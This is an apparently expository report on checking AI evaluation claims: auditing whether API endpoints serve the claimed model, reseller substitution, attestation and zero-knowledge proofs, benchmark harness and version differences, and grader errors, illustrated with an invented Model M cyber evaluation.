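A flagged endpoint does not necessarily perform worse. On a set of programming exercises, the MMD between two endpoints correlated only moderately with the difference in their accuracy ($R^2 = 0.392$), partly because weak systems can fail in different ways. A reviewer who finds that M's outputs have changed has a reason to re-run the 200 cyber tasks, but no estimate of the new score. If the outputs appear unchanged, she can be somewhat confident that M behaves the same on the kinds of prompt she used, but less confident that it does on the cyber tasks.

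### Honest servers also differ

Gao and colleagues already had to allow for more than one honest way to serve Llama. Hosts commonly run it at full precision or at 16 bits, so the audit flagged an endpoint only if its outputs differed significantly from both. A null hypothesis that allows several distributions is called *composite*. If $C$ is the set of acceptable configurations and $P_c$ is the output distribution under configuration $c$, it reads:

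$$H_0:\ Q = P_c \ \text{ for some } c \in C$$

Besides precision, an honest host may choose its own default temperature, add a system prompt, penalize repetition or run different serving software. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) measured large MMD values between copies of the same model, even with a reputable host, and concluded that such tests "cannot be fully trusted". Some of these differences are trivial. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) found that the MMD test flagged one host's copy of Mistral in every trial. The host was omitting the space at the start of each reply, and restoring it cut the rate to 21%.

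An auditor can avoid these false alarms by adding more configurations to $C$, but this can reduce the test's power. She has to set the alarm threshold above what every configuration in $C$ would normally produce, so each addition can raise the threshold but never lower it.

Whoever draws up $C$ also decides which differences matter, and that decision should depend on the purpose of the check. A customer checking whether a reseller is passing off a cheap model as an expensive one can ignore a new system prompt. A reviewer of Model M's cyber score has to take it into account, because the prompt might change how many tasks M attempts.

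Three newer methods deal with honest variation in different ways.

**The rank-based uniformity test** of Zhu and colleagues needs only one API response per prompt. The auditor generates 100 responses to the same prompt with her own copy of the model. She scores each response, including the API's, by how far down the model's list of likely next tokens its tokens were. She then finds where the API's score ranks among the other 100. If the API serves the same model, its response is equally likely to fall anywhere, so its percentile ranks over many prompts should be uniform. The auditor checks this with a standard test (Cramér–von Mises).

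Zhu and colleagues simulated hosts that sent between 0% and 100% of their traffic to an altered model, and averaged the test's power over that range. Average power was between 0.86 and 0.90 when the alteration was a hidden system prompt meant to remove safety behaviour, but at most 0.05 for 8-bit versions of Gemma and Mistral. The MMD test did hardly better on those 8-bit versions. The method also requires the weights, so an outside reviewer of Model M could not use it.

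**KBF**, short for "knowledge boundary as fingerprint", works without the weights. Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *KBF*, start from the observation that models differ most at the edge of their knowledge. Almost every model gets well-known facts right, and a model's answers about very obscure ones vary from one request to the next. Between the two lie questions that a model answers consistently, sometimes with the same wrong number each time, while other models answer them differently. The auditor collects such questions through the official API and keeps those whose answers survive changes of prompt and settings. She then asks them again, to measure how often the official model disagrees with its own stored answers, and takes the 99% upper confidence limit $p_0$ of that rate. Finally, she puts the questions to the suspect endpoint and counts $k$ mismatches in $n$ valid answers. The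 endpoint fails if

$$\Pr(X \ge k) < 0.05, \qquad X \sim \mathrm{Binomial}(n, p_0)$$

Claude Opus 4.6 gave different answers on repeated runs for 4.3% of its 681 questions. That puts $p_0$ at about 6.4%, and a suspect endpoint would have to differ on roughly 8% of the answers to fail the check.

Fang and colleagues compared 16 hosted models. KBF detected all 155 substitutions in which the replacement was in the same price class as the claimed model or a cheaper one, and it raised no false alarms in 16 comparisons of a model with itself. They then varied the role prompts, temperatures and supplied documents for five models. KBF again made no errors, while the MMD test raised 29 false alarms in 30 honest trials. This comparison calls for some caution because Fang and colleagues ran the competing methods themselves, and Gao and colleagues designed the MMD test to detect this sort of difference.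 Whether the 29 alarms were false depends on what belongs in $C$. KBF's robustness to these changes is useful for checking a reseller, but it is partly a drawback for checking a safety evaluation, since a pass would not rule out a new system prompt.

**API-TAIL** looks for an endpoint that sends only some of its requests to another model. *API-TAIL* (2026), a preprint from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, assumes that an honest change of settings shifts all the responses together, while partial substitution adds a few that stand out. The auditor runs the claimed model locally and calculates how surprising each response is. For a response of $L$ tokens,

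$$z = \frac{\sum_{t=1}^{L}(s_t - H_t)}{\sqrt{\sum_{t=1}^{L}\sigma_t^2}}$$

where $s_t$ is the surprisal of token $t$ (minus the logarithm of its probability), and $H_t$ and $\sigma_t^2$ are the mean and variance that the model would give for that token. The auditor looks for the one temperature that brings the scores of the whole batch closest to balancing around zero, which removes most of a common shift, and then counts the responses with $z$ above 3. She gets the alarm threshold by running the same procedure on 16 to 19 legitimate configurations and taking the highest of their 95th percentiles.

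The false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9% on 26 endpoints that TokenRhythm classed as honest. The company had excluded ten others that used very low precision, added their own system prompts or ignored the temperature setting, so the figure applies to fairly ordinary hosts. With 200 requests, API-TAIL detected a 10% substitution rate with a power of at least 0.69 in 13 of 16 combinations of substitute model and request type. The MMD and rank-based tests had no power against the main substitutes at that rate when TokenRhythm calibrated them to the same legitimate configurations.

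In all three remaining combinations, the substitute was Qwen3.6-27B, the release before the claimed Qwen3.8-27B, and the power was 0.33, 0.42 and zero. A neighbouring version is also the substitute a reviewer is most likely to meet when a provider redirects an alias. A redirected alias changes every response rather than a tenth of them, which should make it easier to detect. But API-TAIL may be the wrong tool for this, because it first removes any shift shared by the whole batch.

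A provider that knows an auditor's probes can defeat any of these tests.

### When the evaluator queries a reseller

An evaluator may be testing the wrong model without suspecting it. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied what they call *shadow APIs*, which resell access to proprietary models in regions where the official provider does not offer it. These services do not document where they send requests. The researchers looked at papers from two 2024 conferences and found 92 projects with public code that called a language model API, 21 of which used at least one shadow API. They then searched for other code that called the same addresses, and in total found 17 such services in 187 papers, 116 of which had passed peer review. Individuals without a transparent identity ran 15 of the 17 services, and four services have since closed.

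Zhang and colleagues tested 24 endpoints across three of the services in depth. Eleven endpoints (45.83%) failed a fingerprint check based on LLMmap, and another three were a substantial distance from the official model. The effect on scores could be large. Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly answered 83.82% of the questions in MedQA, a medical benchmark, through Google's own API, but about 37% through each of the three services. Some harmfulness scores were well below the official figure and others were nearly double it, so a safety result obtained through these services could make the named model look safer or more dangerous than it is.

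A lower score shows that an endpoint does not reproduce the official model's performance, but the cause could be an unstable service. The researchers mention substitution only when the outputs match a specific other model, and even then they say the match supports that conclusion but does not prove it or establish what the operator intended. A pass covers only the period of the test, since the operator could change the backend the next day. The results also do not extend to the 14 services the researchers did not test.

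Fang and colleagues found a similar problem on reseller platforms. KBF flagged 7 of 28 endpoints on six platforms, and six of those seven were sold as Claude models. The evidence is much stronger for some endpoints than for others. One sold as Claude Opus 4.6 answered 47.9% of the questions differently from the official model, while two others differed on 8.2% and 9.0%, close to the threshold for being flagged.

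A citation such as "GPT-5, accessed by API" should also name the company that received the requests. If that company is a reseller, the evaluator should also report a fingerprint check from the same days as the test.

### Attestation and zero-knowledge proofs

All the behavioural tests so far compare distributions of outputs. *DiFR* (2025) contrasts the MMD and rank-based tests with checks that rely on a shared sampling seed. An auditor who has the weights and knows the seed can recompute a response and compare it almost token by token with the one she received. This removes most of the randomness that makes the other tests need large samples. She needs the provider's cooperation, and for a closed model she needs the weights as well.

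*Attestation* gives evidence about the computation instead of the outputs. It relies on a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that is meant to keep even the machine's operator from tampering with what runs inside it. Ristea and Mavroudis describe how a provider could use one for a hosted model. When the service starts, the provider commits to the weights and serving configuration by loading them into the environment, and the hardware records a measurement of what it loaded. An attestation report ties this measurement to a signing key held inside the environment. The environment uses that key to sign each response.

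A reviewer of Model M would check the signature on a response, check that the report is genuine, and compare its measurement with the one she expects. She would not need to see the weights. To connect the 4% with the model that customers use, she would need to compare a report from the March evaluation with one from the customer-facing service and look for the parts that match. The two reports could not be identical, because the developer switched the misuse filter off for the test.

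She would still have to trust the chip maker, whose key makes the report credible. She would also have to trust that someone had inspected the measured software, since a faulty program also has a valid hash. Ristea and Mavroudis add that the provider must set up the environment properly, and that attestation offers no protection against a provider that controls the whole attestation infrastructure. The report also doesn't cover any filter or router that runs outside the protected environment.

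A *zero-knowledge proof* does without the trusted chip. The developer publishes a commitment $h$ to its secret weights $w$, which works like a sealed envelope: it hides the contents, but the developer cannot swap them later. For a prompt $x$ and a response $y$, the developer then computes a proof that

$$\exists\, w:\ \mathrm{Commit}(w) = h \ \text{ and } \ F_w(x) = y$$

where $F_w$ is the model's computation with weights $w$. Anyone can check the proof without learning $w$. In the same way, the developer could prove that the settings stayed within declared limits, or that a scoring program applied to the proven responses gives 8 out of 200. If the model samples at random, the developer also has to commit to the random numbers in advance, or it could choose the ones that gave the result it wanted. The reviewer has to trust the cryptography and the proof software, and she needs separate evidence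 that customers get the model behind $h$.

Neither approach is in ordinary use, because attestation is expensive and zero-knowledge proofs take a lot of computation. Ristea and Mavroudis name cost as the main limitation of attestation but give no figure. They say a commercial service would need suitable hardware, a lot of engineering and a key management system that does not yet exist for AI. For zero-knowledge proofs, Gao and colleagues cited a 2022 system that took 41 minutes to prove one prediction by MobileNet, a small image model. Researchers have since built proof systems for language models, so that figure is a poor guide to how long proofs take now, but an agent evaluation still involves an enormous amount of computation. Model M could use up to 100,000 tokens on each of 200 tasks, so an evaluator might have to prove up to 20 million tokens.

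Neither method would stop the developer from running the evaluation ten times and publishing only the proof of the lowest score. To rule that out, the developer would have to register the run beforehand or disclose all its runs.

### Model M's fingerprint

The invented record for Model M now looks like this.

| Evidence | Entry for Model M | What a reviewer can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Provider fingerprint | Backend string from every response, 31 distinct values in all | Compare the set with strings from later requests |
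| Behavioural fingerprint | 1,000 responses to 25 everyday prompts (40 each), collected from the test server between 9 and 13 March | Test later outputs against the March sample |
| Normal variation | A second set of 1,000 responses from the same server and week | Measure how far M's outputs differ when nothing has changed |
| Comparison with the release | 1,000 responses from the customer service on 23 March; MMD test against the March sample gives p = 0.41 | Check the claim that customers got the tested weights |
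| Weights hash | In the version pin, on file with the developer | Nothing without access to the weights |
| Attestation | None | Nothing |

The comparison with the release gives some support to the version pin's entry that the tested weights are the released ones, which previously rested on the developer's word. This support is not independent, because the developer's staff collected the March sample. An outside evaluator with access before the release could have collected the same 1,000 responses in an afternoon, and a reviewer could then rely on them without trusting the developer.

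The sample could also help the reviewer who got 30 successes through the alias in May. She can send the 25 prompts to both the alias and the dated snapshot. If only the alias's responses differ from the March sample, the alias probably now points to a newer model, and her 30 successes are weak evidence about the developer's count. If neither differs, she should check her own harness first. This test is faster and cheaper than re-running all the cyber tasks.

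The everyday prompts never trigger the misuse filter, though, so the provider could replace the filter without changing the profile, even though the customer version's cyber score might change a great deal. Adding a few harmless security questions that the filter sometimes blocks would make the profile more relevant to the claim.

The developer offers the 4% as evidence until September, and a reviewer might repeat the comparison every week until then. If nothing has changed and the weekly results are independent, testing at the 5% level for 26 weeks gives her a 74% chance of at least one false alarm. Testing at the 0.1% level lowers that chance to below 3%, but she needs more responses each week to keep the same power.

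## Protocol names: what was measured and how

A reviewer who knows exactly which system answered still can't interpret its score until she knows what the evaluators asked it to do. Citations usually cover this with a benchmark name, such as MMLU or ARC-AGI-3. A benchmark supplies tasks and some way of scoring them, but whoever runs it has many choices left to make, so two evaluators can follow different protocols under one name. A protocol name is useful only if a reader can get from it to each of these components:

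| Component | What the reader needs | How it could affect Model M's 4% |
|---|---|---|
| Task set | Version, and split (which part of the set) | A new version might repair exercises that nobody could solve |
| Prompt | Template and any worked examples | M might not know how to report the secret string |
| Harness | Name and commit, including how it handles long histories | M might lose its record of what it has tried |
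| Tools and network | Everything M could use or reach | With web access, M might find published solutions |
| Budgets | Tokens and time allowed | M might run out halfway through an attack |
| Attempts | Number per task, and how they combine | Any success in ten is easier than success at the first try |
| Exclusions | Tasks or runs left out, with reasons | If 40 tasks crashed and the developer left them out, 8 of 160 is 5% |
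| Scoring rule | What counts as success | Partial credit would raise the score |
| Aggregation | How task scores become one number | Weighting could move it either way |

Aggregation is easy to overlook. Suppose 100 of the exercises are variants of one puzzle, the other 100 are all different, and M's 8 successes are all among the different ones. A plain average gives 4%. An evaluator might reasonably give the variants less weight by dividing each task's weight by the square root of the number of tasks in its family. The variants would then have a total weight of 10 and the other tasks 100, so M would score 8/110, or 7.3%.

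### MMLU: one exam, several tests

LLaMA 65B's two MMLU scores, 63.7 and 48.8, belong to the early history of this problem. In 2023 Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, found that different implementations of MMLU gave the same model different scores. Open Evals' *What is model evaluation about?*, a guide to testing language models, describes three ways to put such a question to a model:

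- **Multiple choice:** the prompt lists the answers as A to D, and the evaluator compares the probabilities that the model assigns to the four letters.
- **Cloze:** the prompt leaves out the options, and the evaluator compares the probabilities of the answer texts.
- **Free generation:** the model writes a reply, and the evaluator checks it.

In an invented example, a model assigns a probability of 0.2 to the correct letter B, 0.05 to each of the other three letters, and 0.6 to an unrelated word. It passes the multiple-choice version because B is the most probable of the four letters, but fails under free generation because it would write the unrelated word.

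For the cloze version, evaluators must also decide how to account for answer length. Longer answers tend to have lower total probabilities, so evaluators usually divide the log-probability by the number of tokens or characters. For example, if the right answer has six tokens and a log-probability of −6, and a wrong one has two tokens and a log-probability of −3, the wrong answer scores higher in total but the right one scores higher per token (−1 versus −1.5).

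A low score may also reflect a badly formatted prompt. Open Evals warns that many models do terribly if the prompt isn't in the format they expect, and that some are extremely sensitive to whether it opens with a start-of-text marker.

### ARC-AGI-3: two harnesses on one day

ARC-AGI-3 consists of unfamiliar turn-based games that come without instructions. Its score compares the number of actions a player needs with a human baseline, so 50% does not mean the player solved half the games. People can solve all of them, yet OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

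When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, ARC Prize published results from two harnesses on the same day. The Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface and carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and uses *compaction*, which summarizes a conversation when it grows too long. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores on the semi-private games:

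| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort settings as well as different harnesses. At equal effort, the gap between harnesses ranges from 36 points at maximum effort to about 80 points at low effort. Astra scored higher with no reasoning effort on the Provider Adapter than at maximum effort on the Standard harness.

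OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already offered an explanation, based on the earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every action, so Sol had to work out the game again each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI retained the reasoning and switched on compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used about a sixth as many output tokens.

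News reports widely compared Astra's 99.9% with a score of 7.8% for Sol. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol's figure came from the Standard harness, and acknowledges that TNW's own launch coverage made the same mistake. The like-for-like comparison is 62.7% for Astra against 7.8% for Sol, still an eightfold increase, assuming that the Standard harness did not change between the two tests. OpenAI's 38.3% for Sol comes from the public games, so it cannot replace the missing Provider Adapter score.

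Secondary claims also omit the harness. OpenAI's launch post quotes Greg Kamradt, ARC Prize's president, as saying that Astra beat the human baseline for action efficiency on 96% of levels, but the quotation doesn't name a harness. According to ARC Prize's analysis, the 96% comes from the Provider Adapter at maximum effort.

By default, ARC Prize's testing policy allows models no code execution or web search and bases each score on a single run. With one run per setting, it is hard to tell whether Astra really plays worse at low effort than at none. As of November 2026, the policy also capped each semi-private run at $10,000, but the twelve Astra runs cost between $17,332 and $49,791. A reviewer therefore can't assume that a run followed the published policy, and needs that run's actual settings and costs.

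### A standard harness or the best one for each model

ARC Prize argues for the Standard harness because it allows a consistent comparison between providers, and believes that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games with it. A shared harness stops companies from climbing a leaderboard by engineering for one test. According to the company blog Noqta, ARC Prize's testing showed that a harness built around specific public games raised Claude Opus 4.6's score to 97.1% on one game but left it at 0% on another.

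OpenAI argues for testing its models with the settings it uses in its own products. It trains its models to build on their earlier reasoning and deploys them that way in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding tool, so a test that discards that reasoning measures a system that few customers use. OpenAI benefits from the higher scores, but ARC Prize's table supports its claim that these settings greatly affect scores.

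A shared harness can also favour some models over others. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI agents, ran five models on the same tasks using both its own software, Vivaria, and Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute. GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly higher on Vivaria, but the other three models did not. The comparison between models would therefore depend on which framework they shared.

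TNW objects that the 99.9% belongs to an assembled system, while OpenAI sells a model. That distinction seems too sharp because, as TNW notes, any developer can switch on the same features through OpenAI's API. François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, makes a more useful distinction. According to Noqta, he accepts general-purpose settings available to all API users, but not harnesses custom-made for the benchmark.

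Which harness is fairer depends on the claim. The Standard harness suits claims about how models compare under equal conditions, and the provider's settings suit claims about what customers will get. Neither is necessarily enough to support a claim that a model can't do something dangerous, because an attacker can choose any harness. The evaluator should therefore look for the strongest one that an attacker could plausibly use. If the developer of Model M used a harness that kept discarding M's reasoning, the 4% could be far below what M can do.

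An evaluator can always keep searching for a stronger harness, though. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3, but according to TNW it later completed all the levels with a harness that Nvidia wrote. Evaluators can only report which harnesses they tried and how they chose among them. METR chooses a harness for each model on a small set of development tasks, then runs the real test on a separate, larger set, which makes it harder to tune the harness to the answers.

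### METR's time horizon: new tasks and a new calculation

METR summarizes what an agent can do as a *time horizon*. The 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, that the agent should complete half the time. METR fits this curve to the agent's results:

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\log h - \log t)}}$$

Here $t$ is the human time for a task, $h$ is the agent's 50% horizon, and $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When $t = h$, the exponent is zero, so the probability of success is one half. METR also gives tasks from large families less weight, using the same square-root rule as the Model M example.

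In January 2026, METR replaced its original protocol, Time Horizon 1 (TH1), with Time Horizon 1.1. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53 others, which took the suite from 170 tasks to 228. The number of tasks that would take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, although METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 and estimated the times for the rest. It also moved its evaluations from Vivaria to Inspect. GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, and one GPT-4 version's fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes.

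METR attributes the changes mainly to the new tasks and to random variation between runs, and less to the move to Inspect. The estimated doubling time for models released since 2023 also fell, from 165 to 131 days, though the two estimates used somewhat different sets of models. Combining old values for early models with new values for recent ones would give another trend. METR did this for its full series, and labeled it clearly, because it had no new estimates for models from before 2023. The resulting doubling time was about 196 days, the same as before.

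On 3 March 2026, METR corrected its fitting procedure, which had included a penalty on $\beta^2$ that made every curve slightly too shallow. A strong model succeeds at most tasks in the suite, so a shallower curve falls to 50% at a longer task length, which gives the model a longer horizon. Removing the penalty cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%, according to METR (2026). The tasks and the name "Time Horizon 1.1" stayed the same, so a citation needs the date of the analysis as well as the version of the suite. For example, Claude Opus 4.5's January value of 320 minutes is a Time Horizon 1.1 result from before the fix, and the corrected value could be as low as 256 minutes.

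METR's public page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, contains a small example of the problem. It presents Time Horizon 1.1 (TH1.1) as current, but an answer further down gives GPT-5 a horizon of "around 2 hours and 17 minutes". That is within a minute of the model's TH1 value and more than an hour below its TH1.1 value from January. The page also describes 6 runs per task, while the March explanation says that METR typically makes 8.

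The March post tested how much other reasonable choices would matter, mostly with Claude Opus 4.6, then the model with the longest horizon. Its 50% horizon fell from 11 hours 59 minutes with all tasks to 7 hours 11 minutes with only the private ones, mainly because it had done very well on a few public machine-learning tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of those tasks, and METR suspects the drop shows how much a handful of tasks can influence the result.

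A stranger result came from editing the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its record was now strictly better. The occasional failures on easy tasks had made the fitted curve shallow. Without them, the curve dropped more steeply and reached 50% at a shorter task length.

METR changed its measurements again in November 2026. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review, describes new tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, and more open-ended ones. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents this update as evidence about abilities relevant to AI research. METR needed a harder suite because it considered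 measurements above 16 hours unreliable with the old one, but the change makes an undated "METR time horizon" even more ambiguous.

### FrontierMath: correcting the problems

FrontierMath is a set of very difficult mathematics problems from the research institute Epoch AI, and Tier 4 is its hardest part. QbitAI, a technology news site, reported in September 2026 that the best score at Tier 4's launch in July 2025 was about 5%, on the original 50 problems. In June 2026, Epoch AI published a corrected set, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, with 43 problems. The update addressed errors in 42% of FrontierMath problems across all tiers.

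According to QbitAI, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected set, which corresponds to 42 of 43 problems. OpenAI reports this as 98% on "FrontierMath Tier 4" in the opening of its launch post, without giving the version. Comparing that score with the 5% from 2025 means comparing results on different sets.

The corrections can't explain most of the rise. If errors were about as common in Tier 4 as elsewhere, more than half of its original problems had no errors, and the best model of 2025 must have failed nearly all of those. The version matters more when scores are close. If an evaluator divided Astra's 42 solutions by the original 50 problems, the score would be 84%. An evaluator using an old answer key might also have marked some of the 42 wrong.

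Published FrontierMath scores have also changed for less obvious reasons. According to TNW, Fortune compared archived snapshots of OpenAI's launch post and found that the score listed for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 went from 87.8% to 78%, and then to 83%. OpenAI told Fortune that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points with the checkpoint, harness and run. Even if so, a reader who saw only "Fable 5.1 on FrontierMath" could not tell which of these had changed. In the same post, Sol's score on the cyber benchmark ExploitBench rose from 5.5% to 11.5%, with the higher score reflecting a reasoning level that is not commercially available for Sol.

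### Version numbers for evaluations

Software projects have long used version numbers to warn users about changes that could break their programs. Inspect Evals, a collection of tests that run on Inspect, applies the idea to evaluations. Its *Comparing Evaluation Results Over Time* explains that each test has a version such as 3-A. The maintainers raise the number after an edit that could affect scores, such as a new scoring rule, dataset, prompt or time limit. They change the letter after an edit that affects only how people call the test, such as a renamed parameter. Results from 3-A can therefore be compared with those from 3-B, but not necessarily with those from 4-B.

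The guide's example is MLE-Bench, which tests models on machine-learning competitions. Version 3-A, from 19 February 2026, skipped a competition about identifying whales because it was no longer available. A week later, version 4-B raised the time limit for each sample to 6 minutes. The guide gives hypothetical scores of 0.909 for GPT-4o on version 3 and 0.955 for GPT-5 on version 4. The longer time limit could account for some or all of the difference.

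An evaluator can get a fair comparison in two ways. One is to *backfill*, or run the old model on the new version. In the guide's example, GPT-4o then gets 0.920, and the gap shrinks from 0.046 to 0.035. The other is to *freeze* the old version and run the new model on it. GPT-5 then gets 0.940, and the gap is 0.031. The standard errors range from 0.044 to 0.07, so none of these gaps is good evidence that GPT-5 is better.

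Backfilling is usually preferable when the old version had mistakes, because freezing it preserves them. A frozen test can also become too easy to distinguish between the strongest models. But backfilling takes more work with every old model, and it depends on access to them. METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models for Time Horizon 1.1, partly because some were no longer publicly available. Freezing also depends on access if the test relies on outside material, as the withdrawn whale competition shows. When neither is possible, the evaluator can still report both scores with their versions, without calculating an improvement.

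EleutherAI, a research group, uses a simpler scheme in its widely used program lm-evaluation-harness. Each task has a single version number, which the maintainers raise after a breaking change, and the program prints it beside the score. Readers can then separate results from before and after a bug fix, provided that papers include the version number with the score.

A version number covers the test's definition but not every choice a user makes. Version 4-B of MLE-Bench lets users set the processor and memory, so two runs of 4-B can give a model different resources. Inspect's logs help by recording the package versions alongside the task version. The scheme also relies on maintainers to recognize which edits matter. Under the Inspect Evals rules, a correction like METR's in March would presumably have required a new number, since it changed the results.

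### Tracing a score to its metric

Version numbers don't help a reader who is looking at the wrong part of a benchmark. Reuel and colleagues therefore give every score a path with up to five levels. For the claim that GPT-5 achieves 0.994 on MATH, the path is:

| Level | Meaning | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Family | Related benchmarks with a common subject or origin | MATH |
| Composite | A collection that presents several benchmarks together, if there is one | Artificial Analysis |
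| Benchmark | One evaluation with its own dataset and scoring method | MATH-500 |
| Split | A part of that benchmark | Advanced math |
| Metric | The scoring rule | Accuracy |

A reader can use the path to look for results on the other splits and benchmarks in the family. Reuel and colleagues attach warnings to these paths rather than to benchmark names, so missing information about one score doesn't cast doubt on every score under the same name.

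The path does not fully specify a protocol, because none of its five levels identifies the harness. Astra's scores of 62.7% and 99.9% would both be listed under the same metric on the same semi-private games. Reuel and colleagues handle such differences separately, by comparing the setups behind scores and checking whether each record includes the temperature and other sampling settings, prompt template, token limit and reasoning setting.

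*Croissant Tasks* (Benjelloun, Martins Bianco and colleagues, 2026) proposes a machine-readable format with more room for these details. It has fields for the input data, the output, the model or code that performs the task, the computing environment, the evaluation and any subtasks. A benchmark's creator can publish a *problem* file with some fields left open, and each evaluator fills them in with a *solution* file. Software can check that the two files match.

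Their simplified MMLU example requires every output to be a single letter from A to D. This rules out an essay as an answer, but it doesn't specify whether the evaluator should compare the letters' probabilities or read generated text, which was one of the differences between MMLU implementations. Whoever fills in the format has to enter such details for the recorded protocol to be precise.

As a demanding test of whether a description is complete, Benjelloun and colleagues suggest having a coding agent build the evaluation from scratch using that description, then checking whether it obtains the published scores. They tried this with five benchmark papers to show that it was feasible. If an agent fails, its own mistakes could be the cause, but a gap in the description is also a likely cause.

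### Model M's protocol

The short protocol entry in Model M's citation stands for the following invented record.

| Component | Entry for Model M |
|---|---|
| Path | The developer's cyber tests; no composite; version 1.2; all 200 tasks; share solved |
| Task files | Private, with a published content hash |
| Prompt | One template for all tasks, with the format of the secret string and no worked examples |
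| Harness | Release 3.4, with its commit hash; retains M's reasoning and uses compaction |
| Choice of harness | Best of three on 20 practice tasks outside the set |
| Tools and network | Command line in an isolated machine; no web access |
| Budgets | 100,000 tokens and two hours per task |
| Attempts | One per task |
| Exclusions | None; three runs restarted after the machine crashed before M's first action |
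| Scoring rule | The correct secret string counts as success; no partial credit |
| Aggregation | Plain average, 8/200 |
| Budget use | M reached the token limit in 31 of its 192 failures |

A reviewer can now judge whether the protocol suits the claim. The choice of harness counts in the developer's favour, because the developer tried several and did not select one on the test itself. The token limit is more worrying, because solving just two of those 31 tasks with a larger budget would have raised M's score to 10 out of 200, or 5%, which is no longer under the threshold. Before accepting the 4%, the reviewer could ask the developer to rerun those 31 tasks with several times as many tokens.

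## Grader identity: who or what assigned the scores

Under Model M's protocol, an output succeeds if it contains the correct secret string. The *grader* is the person or program that decides which of the 200 outputs contain it. The *evaluator* is the organisation that runs the test and reports the result. A citation should name both, because they can have different interests. An outside institute might test a company's model with a judge made by the same company, and could truthfully call the evaluation independent even though the company's own product assigned every score.

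The other details to record depend on the kind of grader.

| Grader | What the citation should record | Typical mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | Code version, answer key, and how the program tidies an answer before comparing it | Rejects a correct answer in an unexpected format |
| Unit tests (small programs that check code) | Version of the tests, software environment, and whether every test must pass | Rejects a working solution or accepts an incomplete one |
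| Human raters | Number, expertise, instructions, and whether they knew who produced each output | Prefer a familiar style |
| Judge | Its own version pin, prompt, rubric and settings, and how it combines several verdicts | Prefers a position, a length or its own model family |
| Mixed panel | All of the above, plus who saw whose verdict and how the panel settled disagreements | Mistakes shared error for agreement |

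Any grader's citation should also report how well it agrees with a trusted standard, usually a careful reading of a sample by experts. A single agreement rate can mislead when successes are rare. A grader that failed every one of M's outputs would be right about 192 of the 200, or 96%. It is more informative to give two rates: the share $a$ of real successes that the grader passes, and the share $b$ of real failures that it wrongly passes. If the true success rate is $p$, the reported rate will on average be

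$$q = a\,p + b\,(1 - p)$$

If experts would flag 4% of model M's outputs, and a grader flags all of those plus 2% of the rest, the grader flags 5.9% in total. That puts M over its threshold, even though the grader agrees with the experts on 98% of the outputs.

### Programs that misgrade

A program applies the same rule to every output, but the rule may be wrong. The blog post *Understanding AI Benchmarks* calls programmatic graders "objective but brittle", because correct code can score zero if its format is slightly off. The answer key can also contain mistakes. *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), by Princeton researchers, describes how such mistakes affected a test of how well AI agents could predict their own success on τ-bench, a customer service benchmark. An agent that confidently solved a task looked overconfident if a wrong answer key marked its solution as incorrect.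 When the researchers kept only tasks without known grading errors, the predictability scores of almost all agents improved.

The best-documented cases involve unit tests. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from open-source Python projects. The model gets a description of an issue and the code from before the fix, and has to repair the code without seeing the tests. A problem counts as solved only if every test passes. OpenAI created the set in 2024 from 1,699 candidate problems, each reviewed by three experts, so these tests had already received more scrutiny than most.

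OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a later audit of 138 of the 500 problems. OpenAI chose the ones that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. At least 59.4% of the audited problems had serious flaws in the tests or the description. In 35.5%, the tests required details that the description did not mention. For example, one test imported a function by a specific name, so a working repair that used any other name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for extra behaviour. For one problem, the description covered a single bug, but the tests came from a change that fixed three.

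OpenAI audited only problems that a strong model often failed, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. It corresponds to 82 problems, or 16.4% of the 500. This selection also tends to miss problems whose tests are too lenient, since models seldom fail them.

The best score on SWE-bench Verified had reached 80.9%, close to the 83.6% maximum that would apply if no model could pass the 82 flawed problems. But GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the description did not explicitly ask for, and the model's reasoning included information about the parameter from the project's release notes. A flawed test can therefore reward memorized project history rather than programming skill.

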